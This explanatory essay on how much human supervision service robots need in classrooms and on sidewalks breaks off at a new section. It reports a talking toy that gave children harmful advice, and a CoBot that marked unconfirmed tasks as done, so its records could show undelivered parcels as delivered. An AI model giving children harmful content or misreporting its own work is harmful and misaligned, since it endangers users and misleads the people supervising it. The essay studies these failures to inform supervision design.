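# How much human supervision service robots need in schools and public places

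## What it means to supervise a service robot

A service robot does useful work for people outside industrial production. Some tutor children or answer questions in class, while others guide visitors around a building, carry parcels along a sidewalk or fetch things for a patient. In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers list education among the uses of service robots and expect them to meet people with little or no training. A factory can train everyone who comes near a machine, but schools and cities cannot train every child or pedestrian who comes near a robot.

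A service robot usually has a human supervisor, who is responsible for noticing its failures and acting on them, either in the room or remotely. An intervention is any occasion when the supervisor stops, corrects, advises or rescues the robot. The amount of supervision a robot needs affects both cost and safety. A robot tutor that needs an adult's full attention saves a school no money. Cheaper supervision will generally catch fewer failures, which makes the robot less safe unless it improves enough to compensate.

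### The robots and where they work

Most robots that teach are social robots, which are service robots that work mainly by talking, gesturing and responding to people. Belpaeme and Tanaka, in a 2021 chapter for the OECD, describe them as tutors, teaching assistants and fellow learners. A tutor works with one child or a small group. In a Dutch study, a robot used a tablet to teach English to five-year-olds in seven 20-minute sessions. Their comprehension scores rose from 3.47 to 7.69 out of 34, roughly what a tablet application achieved. An assistant addresses the whole class. In an Iranian school, a small humanoid nicknamed Nima stood beside the English teacher for five weeks. Its class of 30 finished with a mean vocabulary score of 39.76, against 30.50 for a class with the teacher alone. Nima never ran the lesson, so the result reflects the teacher and robot working together. As a fellow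 learner, the robot plays a weaker pupil whom the children instruct. Supervising it must be odd, because the teacher has to tell the robot's scripted mistakes from its real ones.

*Social robots for education* (Ferrer and Aymerich Franch, 2026) uses documents to trace 206 deployments of social robots in education, covering 28 countries and 43 robot models. The sites include kindergartens, primary and secondary schools, universities and occupational therapy centers. The most common functions were edutainment, entertainment, teaching programming skills and psychological support. Tutoring in a school subject is not among them, unless some of it falls under edutainment.

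Hospitals and care homes have seen similar numbers. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer (2021), in *Socially assistive robots’ deployment in healthcare settings*, traced 279 deployments in health and elderly care. *Liaison, safeguard, and well-being* (2020) covers 240 cases from the COVID-19 pandemic, involving 86 robot models. These counts are minimums, since they include only robots that somebody wrote about. They also don't show how many robots worked alone, because the pandemic database includes some teleoperated robots, for instance where a country had no other case.

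The teachers who supervise classroom robots may mostly be enthusiasts. *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (2025) reports, based on its author's experience with German schools, that the use of social robots in lessons there depends almost entirely on individual teachers' commitment. If that is also true elsewhere, the people who have supervised these robots so far are probably more attentive and more forgiving than the average teacher would be.

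### Five arrangements, and one misheard answer

Suppose a robot is helping a nine-year-old work out 62 − 38. She correctly says "twenty-four", but the robot's speech recognition returns "thirty-four". A pupil who borrowed a ten and forgot to take it off the tens column would get that answer, so the robot prepares a sensible hint for a mistake she did not make. What happens next depends on where the supervisor is.

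Under teleoperation, a person controls the robot's actions directly, from nearby or far away. When a child answers "twenty-four", the operator hears her and has the robot praise her, so an error in the robot's speech recognition doesn't matter. In a field study in 29 classrooms in the Korean city of Daegu, a distant English teacher used a computer to control a robot called Engkey, which showed the teacher's face on its screen. Belpaeme and Tanaka argue for this arrangement because a human teacher can cope with the wide range of things children say and need, which the AI of 2021 could not. It requires one person's full attention for as long as the robot is running. Operating a complete humanoid body at a distance was still rare when Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova (2013) reviewed the technique for uses such as therapy and telemedicine in *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*.

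Researchers use a form of teleoperation called Wizard of Oz, in which a hidden operator controls the robot while the child believes it is acting by itself. This method works well for studying how children respond to a robot that nobody can build yet. It provides no evidence about a robot's own hearing or judgment, because the operator supplies both. Readers who skip the methods section can easily attribute the operator's skill to the robot.

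When a teacher must approve each action, the robot listens and chooses an action itself, then waits. The hint about borrowing appears on the teacher's tablet. The teacher, who also heard the girl, rejects it and picks praise instead, so the wrong hint never reaches the child. But the teacher has to follow every exchange closely enough to know the right action, which is almost as much work as operating the robot. SPARC, a method in which a robot learns from a teacher's approvals, builds on this arrangement.

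A teacher who watches the robot and can stop it lets it go ahead. The robot gives its hint, the girl looks puzzled, and the teacher tells her, "No, you had it right." By then the girl has been wrongly corrected for perhaps ten seconds. Watching and approving are both forms of supervised autonomy, in which the robot chooses its actions while a person watches and can approve, stop or replace them. In practice, they differ in whether the person acts before or after the failure reaches the child.

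Under remote assistance, the robot works alone, and a distant person helps only when it calls or an alarm goes off. Operators of delivery fleets also tend to work this way. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* contrasts teleoperated robots, which need a person throughout the task, with delivery robots, which can take orders at intervals and run without oversight in between. A robot tutor might call for help after three failed attempts to understand an answer. If no help comes, it should enter a safe stop, the state a robot enters by itself when it cannot continue safely. Neither measure helps the girl with her subtraction, because the recognizer returned a clear number that fitted a common mistake, and nothing triggered a call for help. This is a silent failure, in which the robot does not detect the problem, carries on and raises no alarm.

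A supervisor who only reviews records afterwards has no part in the lesson. That evening the teacher opens the log and reads that the girl answered 34 and received a hint about borrowing. Unless the log includes sound, it repeats the robot's mishearing, and the teacher may conclude that the girl needs more practice with borrowing. With a sound recording, the teacher can find the mistake, apologize the next day and change the settings to improve later lessons, but it is too late to correct that one.

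Actual deployments mix these arrangements. A school could let a robot mark sums on its own, require approval before it says anything about a child's feelings, and review the logs on Fridays. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, therefore examines autonomy function by function, identifying which sensing and acting capabilities developers automate and which they leave to people. The review responds in part to a complaint in earlier literature that researchers do not explain why they chose a particular level of autonomy.

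### The supervisor's jobs

Supervising a robot involves more than watching it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed this wider view for machinery in general. His paper *Human–Robot Interaction* (2016) traces the field from mechanical arms that handled nuclear waste under continuous human control to robots that use artificial intelligence under human supervisory control. Strictly, supervisory control means that a person sets goals and adjusts them from time to time while a computer senses and acts in between. Full teleoperation therefore falls outside the definition, though the distinction will matter little to a school that pays for an operator.

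Sheridan lists five tasks for a supervisor: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. For the arithmetic robot, planning means deciding which children use it, for how long and on what problems. Teaching here means instructing the robot by loading the exercises, setting which answers count as correct and choosing what it does when a child goes quiet. Monitoring means watching the robot in use. Intervening means interrupting the robot to stop it or take over, as an elevator operator does by pressing a button to reopen the doors for a late passenger. Learning means using this experience to make the next plan. For example, a teacher might notice after two weeks that the robot mishears softly spoken children, and have them type their answers. Some versions of the list add a sixth task, diagnosing the problem, between monitoring and intervening.

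The supervisor's tasks repeat on different timescales. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat within seconds. Interventions often lead to new instructions for the robot, which takes longer, and what the supervisor learns feeds back into planning over days or weeks. When a school moves from watching the robot to assisting it remotely, it mainly reduces the work of monitoring. Someone still has to plan the sessions and set up the robot, and learning from the sessions becomes harder because a supervisor outside the room sees only the data the robot sends.

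### Competence, reliability and autonomy

Engineers have tried for decades to rate human involvement on a scale. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* describes an early ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank. At the bottom the machine does what the operator requires, further up it offers options for the person to choose from, and at the top it makes all the decisions. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, adapted the idea to robots, with levels from teleoperation to full autonomy. The technical report behind that paper describes a ten-point taxonomy and argues that the useful question is what a robot should do, and to what extent, rather than what it can do. The framework ties the level to features of the person (trust, acceptance, awareness of the situation), of the robot (reliability, intelligence, transparency)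 and of the task and its surroundings. A designer can use these features to judge whether a level suits a particular job.

*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* criticizes this tradition, including Beer and colleagues, for reducing autonomy to a single dimension, the amount of human involvement. The criticism seems right, and it matters for supervision. Beer and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can carry out its own operations without external control, but "can" is ambiguous here. It might mean that the robot is able to do the task, that it does the task dependably, or that it is allowed to do the task unattended.

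It is better to distinguish a robot's competence, reliability and autonomy. Competence is what the robot can do, such as marking spoken answers to subtraction problems. Reliability is how often it does so correctly. A reliability figure is meaningful only alongside the operating conditions, which are the places, times, users and tasks for which someone has shown the robot to work. A quiet room with one child is a different condition from a classroom before lunch. Autonomy is what the robot is allowed to do alone. A school or an operator decides this, so a robot can have more or less autonomy than its competence and reliability justify.

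A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, but gives almost no evidence of how reliably it does so. Suppose, with invented figures, that a child gives 20 answers in a session. A robot that hears 95% of them correctly makes one mistake per session on average, and one that hears 99% correctly makes one every five sessions. A visitor who watches ten answers would probably see no mistake from either robot. Similarly, students found the classroom humanoids of 2025 helpful and interesting despite glitches in conversation, but *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* concludes that they were not robust enough in every respect for continuous autonomous use.

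*Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) sets out a four-level scale in which a more competent robot does not need less supervision unless it is also more reliable. Between levels two and three, the robot advances from simple rule-based tasks to specialist work at a human level, but supervision stays continuous. Supervision eases only at level four, where the robot is as reliable as a human expert and consults people when it judges that it needs to. Li offers the scale as a set of definitions, not as a finding from field trials, so it describes what would have to improve but is not evidence that any robot has reached level four.

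The same robot can also have more permission in some respects than in others. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* treats autonomy as a relation between agents, in which one may depend on another for one task but not for the next. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of clinical robots, recommends reporting autonomy along four dimensions so that a single label does not hide the differences: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without human input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. The arithmetic robot might score high on the first three while the teacher keeps every role in the fourth.

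### How often, how bad, and who notices

Whether a given arrangement is good enough depends on three quantities: how often the robot fails, how much harm a failure does, and how likely someone is to notice in time. For any one kind of failure, a rough estimate of the harm that gets through is

harm per session = failures per session × harm per failure × (1 − chance that someone notices in time)

and the total is the sum over all the kinds of failure. The formula assumes that a failure somebody notices in time does no harm, which is generous. "In time" also means very different things. A teacher can put right a wrong hint at any point in the lesson, and perhaps the next morning, while a delivery robot that rolls off the curb into traffic may leave a second or two.

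The three quantities affect one another, so a robot that fails less often can still leave more failures unnoticed. The robot described earlier mishears one answer per session, and the teacher beside the child notices nine failures in ten, so an average of 0.1 failures per session go unnoticed. If the robot improves to one mishearing every five sessions, the teacher may reasonably leave to help other children and notice only three failures in ten. The robot then fails a fifth as often, but 0.14 failures per session go unnoticed. If the teacher acts on every failure noticed, the intervention rate, the number of interventions per session, drops from 0.9 to 0.06, which a school judging the robot by that rate would see as a fifteenfold improvement.

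## How robots fail among children and the public, and which failures they miss

A robot that detects its own failure saves its supervisor most of the work, because it stops or calls for help without anyone having to watch it. The failures that go unhandled are mainly those the software doesn't detect, and a robot among children or pedestrians can fail in many such ways.

### What a robot can and cannot notice

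*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviews 52 studies of robot failures from the point of view of the people who have to deal with them. It defines a failure as any degraded state in which a robot's behavior departs from what is ideal, normal or correct, including behavior that only looks wrong to the people nearby. A fault produces an error, which may then produce a failure that people can see. For example, poor lighting can cause face recognition to misidentify a child, and the robot may then greet her by her sister's name.

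Honig and Oron-Gilad's taxonomy separates technical failures, which come from hardware or software, from interaction failures, which come from the uncertainty of dealing with people and changing surroundings. Interaction failures include the robot's breaches of social norms and people's mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or forgetting to switch the robot off. The taxonomy rates severity by the effect on the robot's functioning and on people's willingness to accept its services in future. Neither rating measures injury, so a failure in which the robot knocks someone down but is undamaged and keeps moving could be rated non-critical for its functioning.

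Sorting failures by what the robot detects is more useful to a supervisor. In the easiest case, the robot stops and reports the reason. For example, when a wheel motor draws too much current, the controller cuts the power and the supervisor receives a message with the fault and the location. A robot can also stop without detecting the reason, for instance because its program has frozen. The supervisor then learns only that it has stopped, or learns nothing if the same fault has cut the connection. Someone has to inspect the robot and may still not find the cause. Research that Honig and Oron-Gilad cite found that even trained roboticists often can't link a failure's symptoms to its cause.

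In a silent failure, the robot keeps working without detecting its error. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives a small example. The robot records the objects it detects and conveys that record to a person. When too much light reaches the camera, the software misses a white glue bottle and leaves it out of the record without flagging an error. A person who can see the bottle will spot the mistake if the robot shows what it has recorded.

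In a social failure, all the robot's parts work, but it says or does something unsuitable, such as looking away from the person it is talking to. In 2022, according to ZDNet Korea, a Serve Robotics delivery robot crossed a police line at the scene of a shooting, though its wheels and sensors may have been working properly. A robot usually gives no alert when it fails socially, because a robot that could recognize an unsuitable remark or route would mostly have avoided it. A separate automatic detector can catch some social failures, but mostly the ones its designers anticipated.

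Research on robot failures is thinnest in the settings that matter to schools and cities. Almost all the studies in the 2018 review examined technical failures. Only one tested children, and only one took place outdoors. In about half of the experiments a hidden operator controlled the robot, and in the other half the researchers programmed the errors, so very few studies recorded unplanned failures. News reports fill part of the gap for delivery robots, but they favor dramatic failures, such as a robot shattering glass on camera, and seldom cover problems like a robot tutor confusing a child.

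### Breakdowns in the classroom

*Breakdowns in children's interactions with a robotic tutor* (Serholt, 2018) examines a robot tutor that spent three and a half months in an elementary school. Children used it repeatedly, alone and in pairs, and Serholt analyzed more than 14 hours of video. In one activity, the robot guided a single child through map reading on a touch table. In the other, it worked with two children to build a sustainable city, according to *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, a later study of breakdowns in conversations between adults and robots.

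A tool works well when its user can think about the job instead of the tool. A "breakdown" here means that the robot behaves unexpectedly and a child who was thinking about the map starts thinking about the robot. The breakdown is temporary if somebody can fix the problem; otherwise, the child disengages.

Serholt found four causes of failure. The robot did not engage children at the start or identify their misunderstandings. Its scaffolding, the hints and prompts meant to lead a child toward an answer, was confusing. The robot was also inconsistent and unfair. The fourth cause was what Serholt calls controller problems.

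Most of these failures would raise no alarm. A robot that cannot identify a misunderstanding cannot report one, and its software will record a confusing hint as a hint delivered. Unfairness is even harder to detect, since it may show only in comparison with how the robot treated the previous child. An adult in the room would therefore do better to watch the children than the robot, because a child who frowns or starts pressing things at random is better evidence of trouble than a status light.

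Serholt's themes sort breakdowns by cause but don't show who repaired them. In *Trouble and Repair in Child–Robot Interaction*, Serholt, Pareto and colleagues (2020) used video of groups of children teaching a robot tutee in a primary school classroom to study repair. They argue that how children handle trouble matters for evaluating a robot's educational benefit as well as for designing it. That seems right, because if the children or a nearby adult keep repairing the interaction, some of the learning is due to them, and a school that takes the adult away might not see the same gain.

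Children who teach a robot have an advantage as supervisors because they know the material and can hear when the robot has misunderstood their explanation. A child whom the robot is teaching often can't tell when it has made a mistake. The girl who correctly answered "twenty-four" might insist on her answer, but a nine-year-old who is unsure about borrowing in subtraction may well believe the robot.

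### Mishearing and unsuitable answers

Speech recognizers have more trouble with children than with adults. Children have higher voices, pronounce words less consistently, and stop and restart mid-sentence. Most recognizers are trained largely on adult speech. In a classroom, other children are also talking in the background.

When an answer comes out blank or as nonsense, the robot can ask the child to repeat it, but it won't detect a plausible mishearing, like "thirty-four" in the subtraction lesson. A better recognizer can make these silent failures more common. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot mishears 10 answers in 100 and 8 of the 10 come out as nonsense, leaving 2 silent failures. A newer recognizer mishears only 4, but because it works partly by predicting which words are likely, 3 of the 4 come out as sensible numbers, so there are more silent failures despite fewer errors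 overall.

Language models have changed what a robot can say as well as what it can hear. Serholt observed that the social robots of her time were typically social only within scripted activities. A teacher could therefore, in principle, read every line before the lesson. A robot that runs on a language model composes each reply during the conversation, so nobody can read its replies in advance.

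The consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested talking toys of this kind for *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, told the testers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual topics. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales afterwards. The microphone, model and loudspeaker had all worked, so the toy had no malfunction to report. The testers found these problems because they were looking for them and kept the conversation going until they appeared. A parent who tries the toy for five minutes would probably hear nothing wrong.

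Factual errors are less shocking than unsuitable remarks and probably harder to catch. A language model gives false answers as fluently as true ones. Adults within earshot will notice an unsuitable remark at once, but they will notice a false date or a faulty explanation only if they know the subject and listen to the whole answer.

### On the sidewalk

A delivery robot mostly fails in front of strangers, who have no duty to respond. The person responsible may be elsewhere with a video feed. Operators say very little about what that person was doing at the time of an accident, though they say a good deal about how rare their accidents are.

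On a Sunday morning in March 2026, a Serve robot named Nasir drove into a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighborhood. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco Robotics, broke the glass of a shelter in Old Town. Nobody was hurt. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* describes security footage of the Serve robot rolling straight into the side panel, and a second video of it slowly moving away with glass still falling off its lid.

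CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* quotes a statement in which Serve says the cleanup began when "we learned about the incident". That wording suggests that nobody at Serve was watching as the robot approached the glass, although it would also fit an alert that the robot sent on impact. Serve did not say how it learned of the crash, or whether software or a person then drove the robot away from the shelter. It said it was still investigating the cause.

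The Coco robot stood still beside the broken glass, so either it stopped by itself or somebody stopped it. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations and safety, said that a team responded immediately and retrieved it. He also said this was the first such collision in more than a million miles, but that figure doesn't explain what went wrong this time. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that Coco told FOX 32, a local television station, that safety was a top priority in how it designs and monitors its systems. Coco did not say in that statement whether anyone was watching this robot. The company announced an internal investigation.

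Two companies' robots hit the same sort of obstacle within days of each other, which suggests that both have difficulty with glass. Cameras and laser scanners can miss a clean pane because light passes through it. Neither company had confirmed that explanation. If it is correct, the robots detected open space, so nothing would have prompted them to call for help, and a remote supervisor would have had to spot the glass on a screen. At Coco's stated top speed of about 5 miles per hour (2.2 meters per second), a robot would travel about four and a half meters if a supervisor took two seconds to see the shelter and press stop.

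There was far more time in Miami, where a Coco robot stopped on a railroad crossing on the evening of January 15, 2026, and was destroyed by a passenger train. Fox Business' *SEE IT* (2026) reports a witness's estimate that the robot had stood there for roughly 15 minutes. The witness also said that a delivery driver phoned Coco with its location, and that the train arrived within minutes of the call. Hansen blamed a rare hardware failure and said that "human safety pilots" monitor the company's robots in real time.

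If so, one of them presumably had a stationary robot on a railroad track on screen for a quarter of an hour. Hansen did not say when the pilot noticed, whether the robot had sent an alert, or whether anyone tried to restart it, sent someone to drag it clear or called the railroad. The pilot may have noticed immediately but had no way to move a robot with dead hardware. Stopping is usually cautious for a delivery robot, but whether it is safe depends on where the robot stops. Two weeks later a member of Congress, Patronis (2026), wrote to the National Transportation Safety Board to ask whether the collision had triggered any reporting requirement. He noted that the robot was small relative to the train and said he could imagine a far more severe case.

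The most serious account of a robot striking one person comes from a lawsuit whose claims have not been tested in court. In 2023, a Starship Technologies delivery robot allegedly knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant, in a garage at Arizona State University. The robot struck her several times, according to a campus police report cited in KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck, injured by a food delivery robot* (2026). 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered Promo Codes to Apologize* quotes passages from the report in which the robot changed direction abruptly, began to drive away after she fell, then reversed toward her again while she was on the ground.

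Perez's complaint alleges negligence and a defective product. It claims that a remote employee was supervising the robot and failed to keep it under control, according to Kurir's *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene*, a Serbian news report. Starship disputes liability, and its lawyers argue that Perez contributed to her own injuries and that some of her health problems predated the incident. The public accounts don't establish whether software or a person put the robot into reverse. If software did, the second approach would be a bad silent failure, since the robot would have hit Perez without registering anything that kept it from approaching her again. If a person did, a better robot might not have prevented the harm, because the supervisor would have caused it.

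In a much milder failure on Monday, August 31, 2026, several Coco robots leaving their Chicago station clogged a sidewalk, and a woman out running filmed them. Coco told ABC7 San Francisco that a deployment error had made several robots reroute simultaneously (*Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Each robot may have been following a reasonable route, in which case none had a fault to report and only someone looking at the whole group could see the problem. Coco did not say whether a remote employee noticed before the runner did, or how the robots got clear. The harm was an inconvenience, but one error left several robots needing attention at the same moment, and a company that plans its staffing as if robots fail one at a time could have too few people to respond.

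The worst reported outcome is also the least documented. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on November 6 that a delivery robot in Estonia had entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people. It is unclear what the robot detected or whether anyone was supervising it. Such an accident still shows that a delivery robot's weight is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since a small robot in the road can cause a crash that injures people it never touches.

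### When people cause the failure

In early 2026, a humanoid robot was entertaining diners at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, when someone accidentally switched it to a more vigorous dance. It was too close to a table, and its hands sent dishes, chopsticks and sauce flying. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reports that one employee grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open its control app. Two more joined in, and all three had to keep ducking to avoid its hands.

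KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that the robot kept marching in place while staff held it, until they deactivated it. The American Bazaar suggests that the robot may have had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. Everyone in the room could see that the robot needed to stop, but the supervisors lacked a quick way to intervene even within arm's reach. The robot only spilled some sauce, but a stop control inside an app would be a poor arrangement for a heavier robot, or for one dancing beside small children.

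In The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos*, an employee attributed the incident to human error. The robot had carried out its command, so its software had no malfunction to detect. Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* that robots often fail to detect people's errors. A robot that measured the space around it before starting to dance would have caught this error.

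People also interfere with robots on purpose, and children do it persistently. Brščić and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, report that children in a Japanese shopping mall repeatedly blocked a robot's path, and that some insulted, kicked or punched it. The researchers combined a statistical model of when such abuse occurs with a simulation of pedestrian movement, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it started. This reduced the abuse in the mall.

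An ordinary obstacle detector would register the children only as a blocked path, and waiting for them to move would prolong their game. The robot needed to recognize that the children were tormenting it, which is a social judgment. The researchers' solution also relied on parents to supervise, without asking them, because the robot tended to head for adults, whose presence discourages abuse.

Adults do similar things to delivery robots. Chicago's records for 2025 include a Coco robot recovered from a canal and three overturned Serve robots, one of them in the middle of a delivery. A tilt sensor can easily detect that a robot has overturned, so the robot should be able to report this failure by itself, but a person still has to come and set it upright.

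The table lists these cases. Where the operator has not disclosed what the robot detected, the third column gives the strongest conclusion that the public accounts support.

| Failure | Harm | Did the robot notice? | Who could have noticed in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor misses a child's misunderstanding | Lost learning; the child may give up | No | An adult watching the child |
| Recognizer returns a plausible wrong answer | Robot corrects a child who was right | No | An adult who heard the answer |
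| AI toy gives unsuitable advice | Exposure to dangerous or sexual content | No | An adult within earshot, after the first few words |
| Serve and Coco robots hit bus shelters | Broken glass, no injuries | Apparently not before impact | A remote supervisor watching at that moment |
| Coco robot halts on railroad tracks | Robot destroyed, no reported injuries | It stopped; whether it sent an alert is undisclosed | Remote staff and passers-by, with about 15 minutes to act |
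| Starship robot strikes a parking attendant (alleged) | Cut arm and back pain | Undisclosed | A remote supervisor, at the latest after the first impact |
| Coco robots crowd a sidewalk | Blocked path | Undisclosed | Staff watching the whole group |
| Robot enters traffic in Estonia | Nine people injured | Undisclosed | A remote supervisor, before it left the sidewalk |
| Restaurant robot dances beside a table | Spilled sauce and scattered tableware | No; it was following a command | The employee who chose the dance |
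| Children obstruct and hit a mall robot | Interrupted work, possible damage | Only after researchers gave it a model of abuse | Parents and other adults nearby |

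## How a robot recognises trouble and calls a person

Some failures never reach the public because the robot detects the trouble early, stops and gets help. This process has six steps, any of which can go wrong: the robot estimates that it may fail, enters a safe stop, calls a person, passes on the context, receives help and resumes work.

Suppose a mesh fence around roadworks blocks a delivery robot's path along the sidewalk. Its planner finds no other route, so the robot stops and alerts a remote assistant. She gets its location, a camera view and a message that the path is blocked. She tells it to use the curb lane for 20 meters, and it carries on.

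If the software mistakes the mesh for open space, the robot does not detect a problem and none of the later steps happens. If it mistakes a shadow for a fence, the robot raises a false alarm, which wastes the assistant's time and delays the delivery. Stopping can also go wrong, as it did on the railroad crossing in Miami. Freezing is also a problem for a robot arm holding a pan of hot water, though letting go would be worse. Stopping is easier for a robot tutor, which can tell the child to fetch the teacher and then stop talking.

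The call fails if the connection is down or every assistant is busy with another robot. To guard against a lost connection, robots commonly send a short signal every few seconds so that the operator's server can raise the alarm when the signals stop. The context sent with a call can also mislead the person if it repeats the robot's own mistake. A robot tutor that misheard "twenty-four" three times might report that the pupil needs help with borrowing, and the teacher would arrive ready to explain it. Sending the sound recording as well would let the teacher hear that the pupil had answered correctly.

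The person can also give help that is wrong or comes too late. The assistant's advice about the curb lane was good for the scene she saw, but a cyclist may have entered the lane since, so the robot needs to check it again before moving.

### The CoBots and the elevator

More than a decade ago, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built CoBots, wheeled office robots designed to ask people for help. They delivered messages, carried objects and escorted visitors. They had a basket but no arms, so they could not press an elevator button. In *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues (2012) describe the arrangement as symbiotic because the robot runs errands for the people in the building and they do the things it can't.

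For each elevator ride, a robot named CoBot-2 asked someone nearby to press the up or down button, tap on its screen which of two elevators was coming, and hold the door. Once inside, it asked the person to press the button for its floor and tell it when they reached that floor. The helper was usually taking the elevator anyway, so helping took little extra effort. CoBot-2 also relied on the people who had ordered a task to load and unload it and press "Done".

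CoBot-2 ran on four floors for two weeks, two hours each weekday. It completed 140 tasks, 66 of which needed the elevator, in a total of 9 hours and 13 minutes. It spent almost a third of that time waiting for people: 62 minutes for help with the elevator, 78 minutes for the people who had ordered the tasks, and 36 minutes for someone to move out of its way.

Better navigation would not have removed most of that waiting. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) presents a later CoBot paper in which a better method for working out the robots' position raised the average distance between operator interventions from 4.79 to 8.13 kilometers. In the two-week deployment, CoBot-2 had an elevator task for about every 130 meters it traveled. Counting only the operators' interventions would have made the CoBots seem to need hardly any help, because unpaid passers-by did most of the helping.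 A delivery company that reports how seldom its staff step in could give the same false impression if pedestrians are freeing its robots from curbs.

According to Veloso, requests for help failed either because nobody helped or because somebody gave the wrong help. If a person told CoBot-2 that it had reached its floor when it hadn't, the robot drove out of the lift, identified the floor from a marker on the ceiling and asked for another ride. It could recover because it had its own evidence about the floor and the mistake delayed it by only a few minutes. If a passer-by wrongly tells a robot that a road is clear, the robot may be hit before it can correct the mistake.

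If nobody helped within five minutes, CoBot-2 emailed the research group a template filled in with its location and situation. If nobody pressed "Done" at the end of a task, it marked the task as complete and moved on. This was harmless when the task was to deliver a spoken message, but the records could show a parcel as delivered while it was still in the robot's basket.

People also helped more readily when the robot was new. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, report an average wait of about one minute at the elevator in the first phase, when curious people were following the robot around. Normally, someone came to the elevator only every 5 to 10 minutes, depending on the floor. Once the novelty had worn off, the robot waited 190 seconds on average before it gave up and went to look for a helper in an office. A short trial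 in a school or a shopping street could therefore overestimate how readily people will help.

Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed 50 people to decide whom the robot should fetch. The respondents' willingness to help depended on whether they were in a meeting and on how often and how recently the robot had asked them. They were also less willing to help again after an unnecessary trip. If the elevator hall was empty when they arrived with the robot, 69% would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if someone else was already there.

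The resulting program sent the robot to the elevator first, where helping was the least trouble for people. If no one helped within a set time, it chose an office based on the distance, how likely the occupant was to be in, not busy, and able to help, and how much the robot had bothered them lately. In simulation, it disturbed about half as many offices on the busier floor as a robot that went straight to an office, and 20% fewer on the quieter one. Veloso reports that going to find helpers saved an average of about four minutes per task compared with only waiting at the elevator.

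A robot tutor that needs an adult will usually have to ask the same teacher every time, while she is teaching, because a classroom has no other offices nearby to try. Her willingness to help would therefore fall much faster than that of the people in a building where a CoBot could go from office to office.

### Asking only when unsure

The CoBots' designers knew in advance that a robot without arms would need help at every elevator. It is harder to make a robot ask for help when it may have misunderstood an instruction. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model that plans the robot's actions will choose one and may assign that choice high confidence. These confidence figures are not reliable enough to use directly, since a model may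 be right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%.

Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases and works even if the confidence figures are inaccurate. The language model first lists four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. Beforehand, people have marked the correct option in n past cases, and each of those cases gets a score:

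score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct option

A high score means the model had little confidence in the right answer. With the n scores sorted from lowest to highest, q is the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate the user will accept. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

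With 99 past cases and ε = 0.15, the rank is 100 × 0.85 = 85. If the 85th lowest score is 0.78, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.22. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.30, both remain and the robot asks which one the person means. If the instruction mentions the plastic bowl and the model gives it 0.93, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead. If all five options get 0.20, none remains and the robot asks.

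The 85% guarantee comes from ranking the new case's score among the 99 old ones. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 85 of those places it is no higher than the 85th old score, so the correct option stays on the list. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the language model is, but a poor model leaves more options on the list, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5 in a test without the physical robot, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%.

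The arithmetic tutor could apply the same rule and threshold to its speech recognizer. If the recognizer gave "thirty-four" a score of 0.65 and "twenty-four" 0.30, the tutor would keep both and ask the girl which she had said, instead of giving her the wrong hint. But if the recognizer gave "thirty-four" 0.95, the tutor would still give her the wrong hint.

The 15% of cases that may fail include two kinds of failure. If several options remain but none is right, the robot asks a person, who can see the problem and halt the task, usually with little harm. If only one option remains and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking anyone. The guarantee limits the total number of failures but not how many are of each kind, which matters a lot to a supervisor because only the first kind involves them.

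### How much the robots asked

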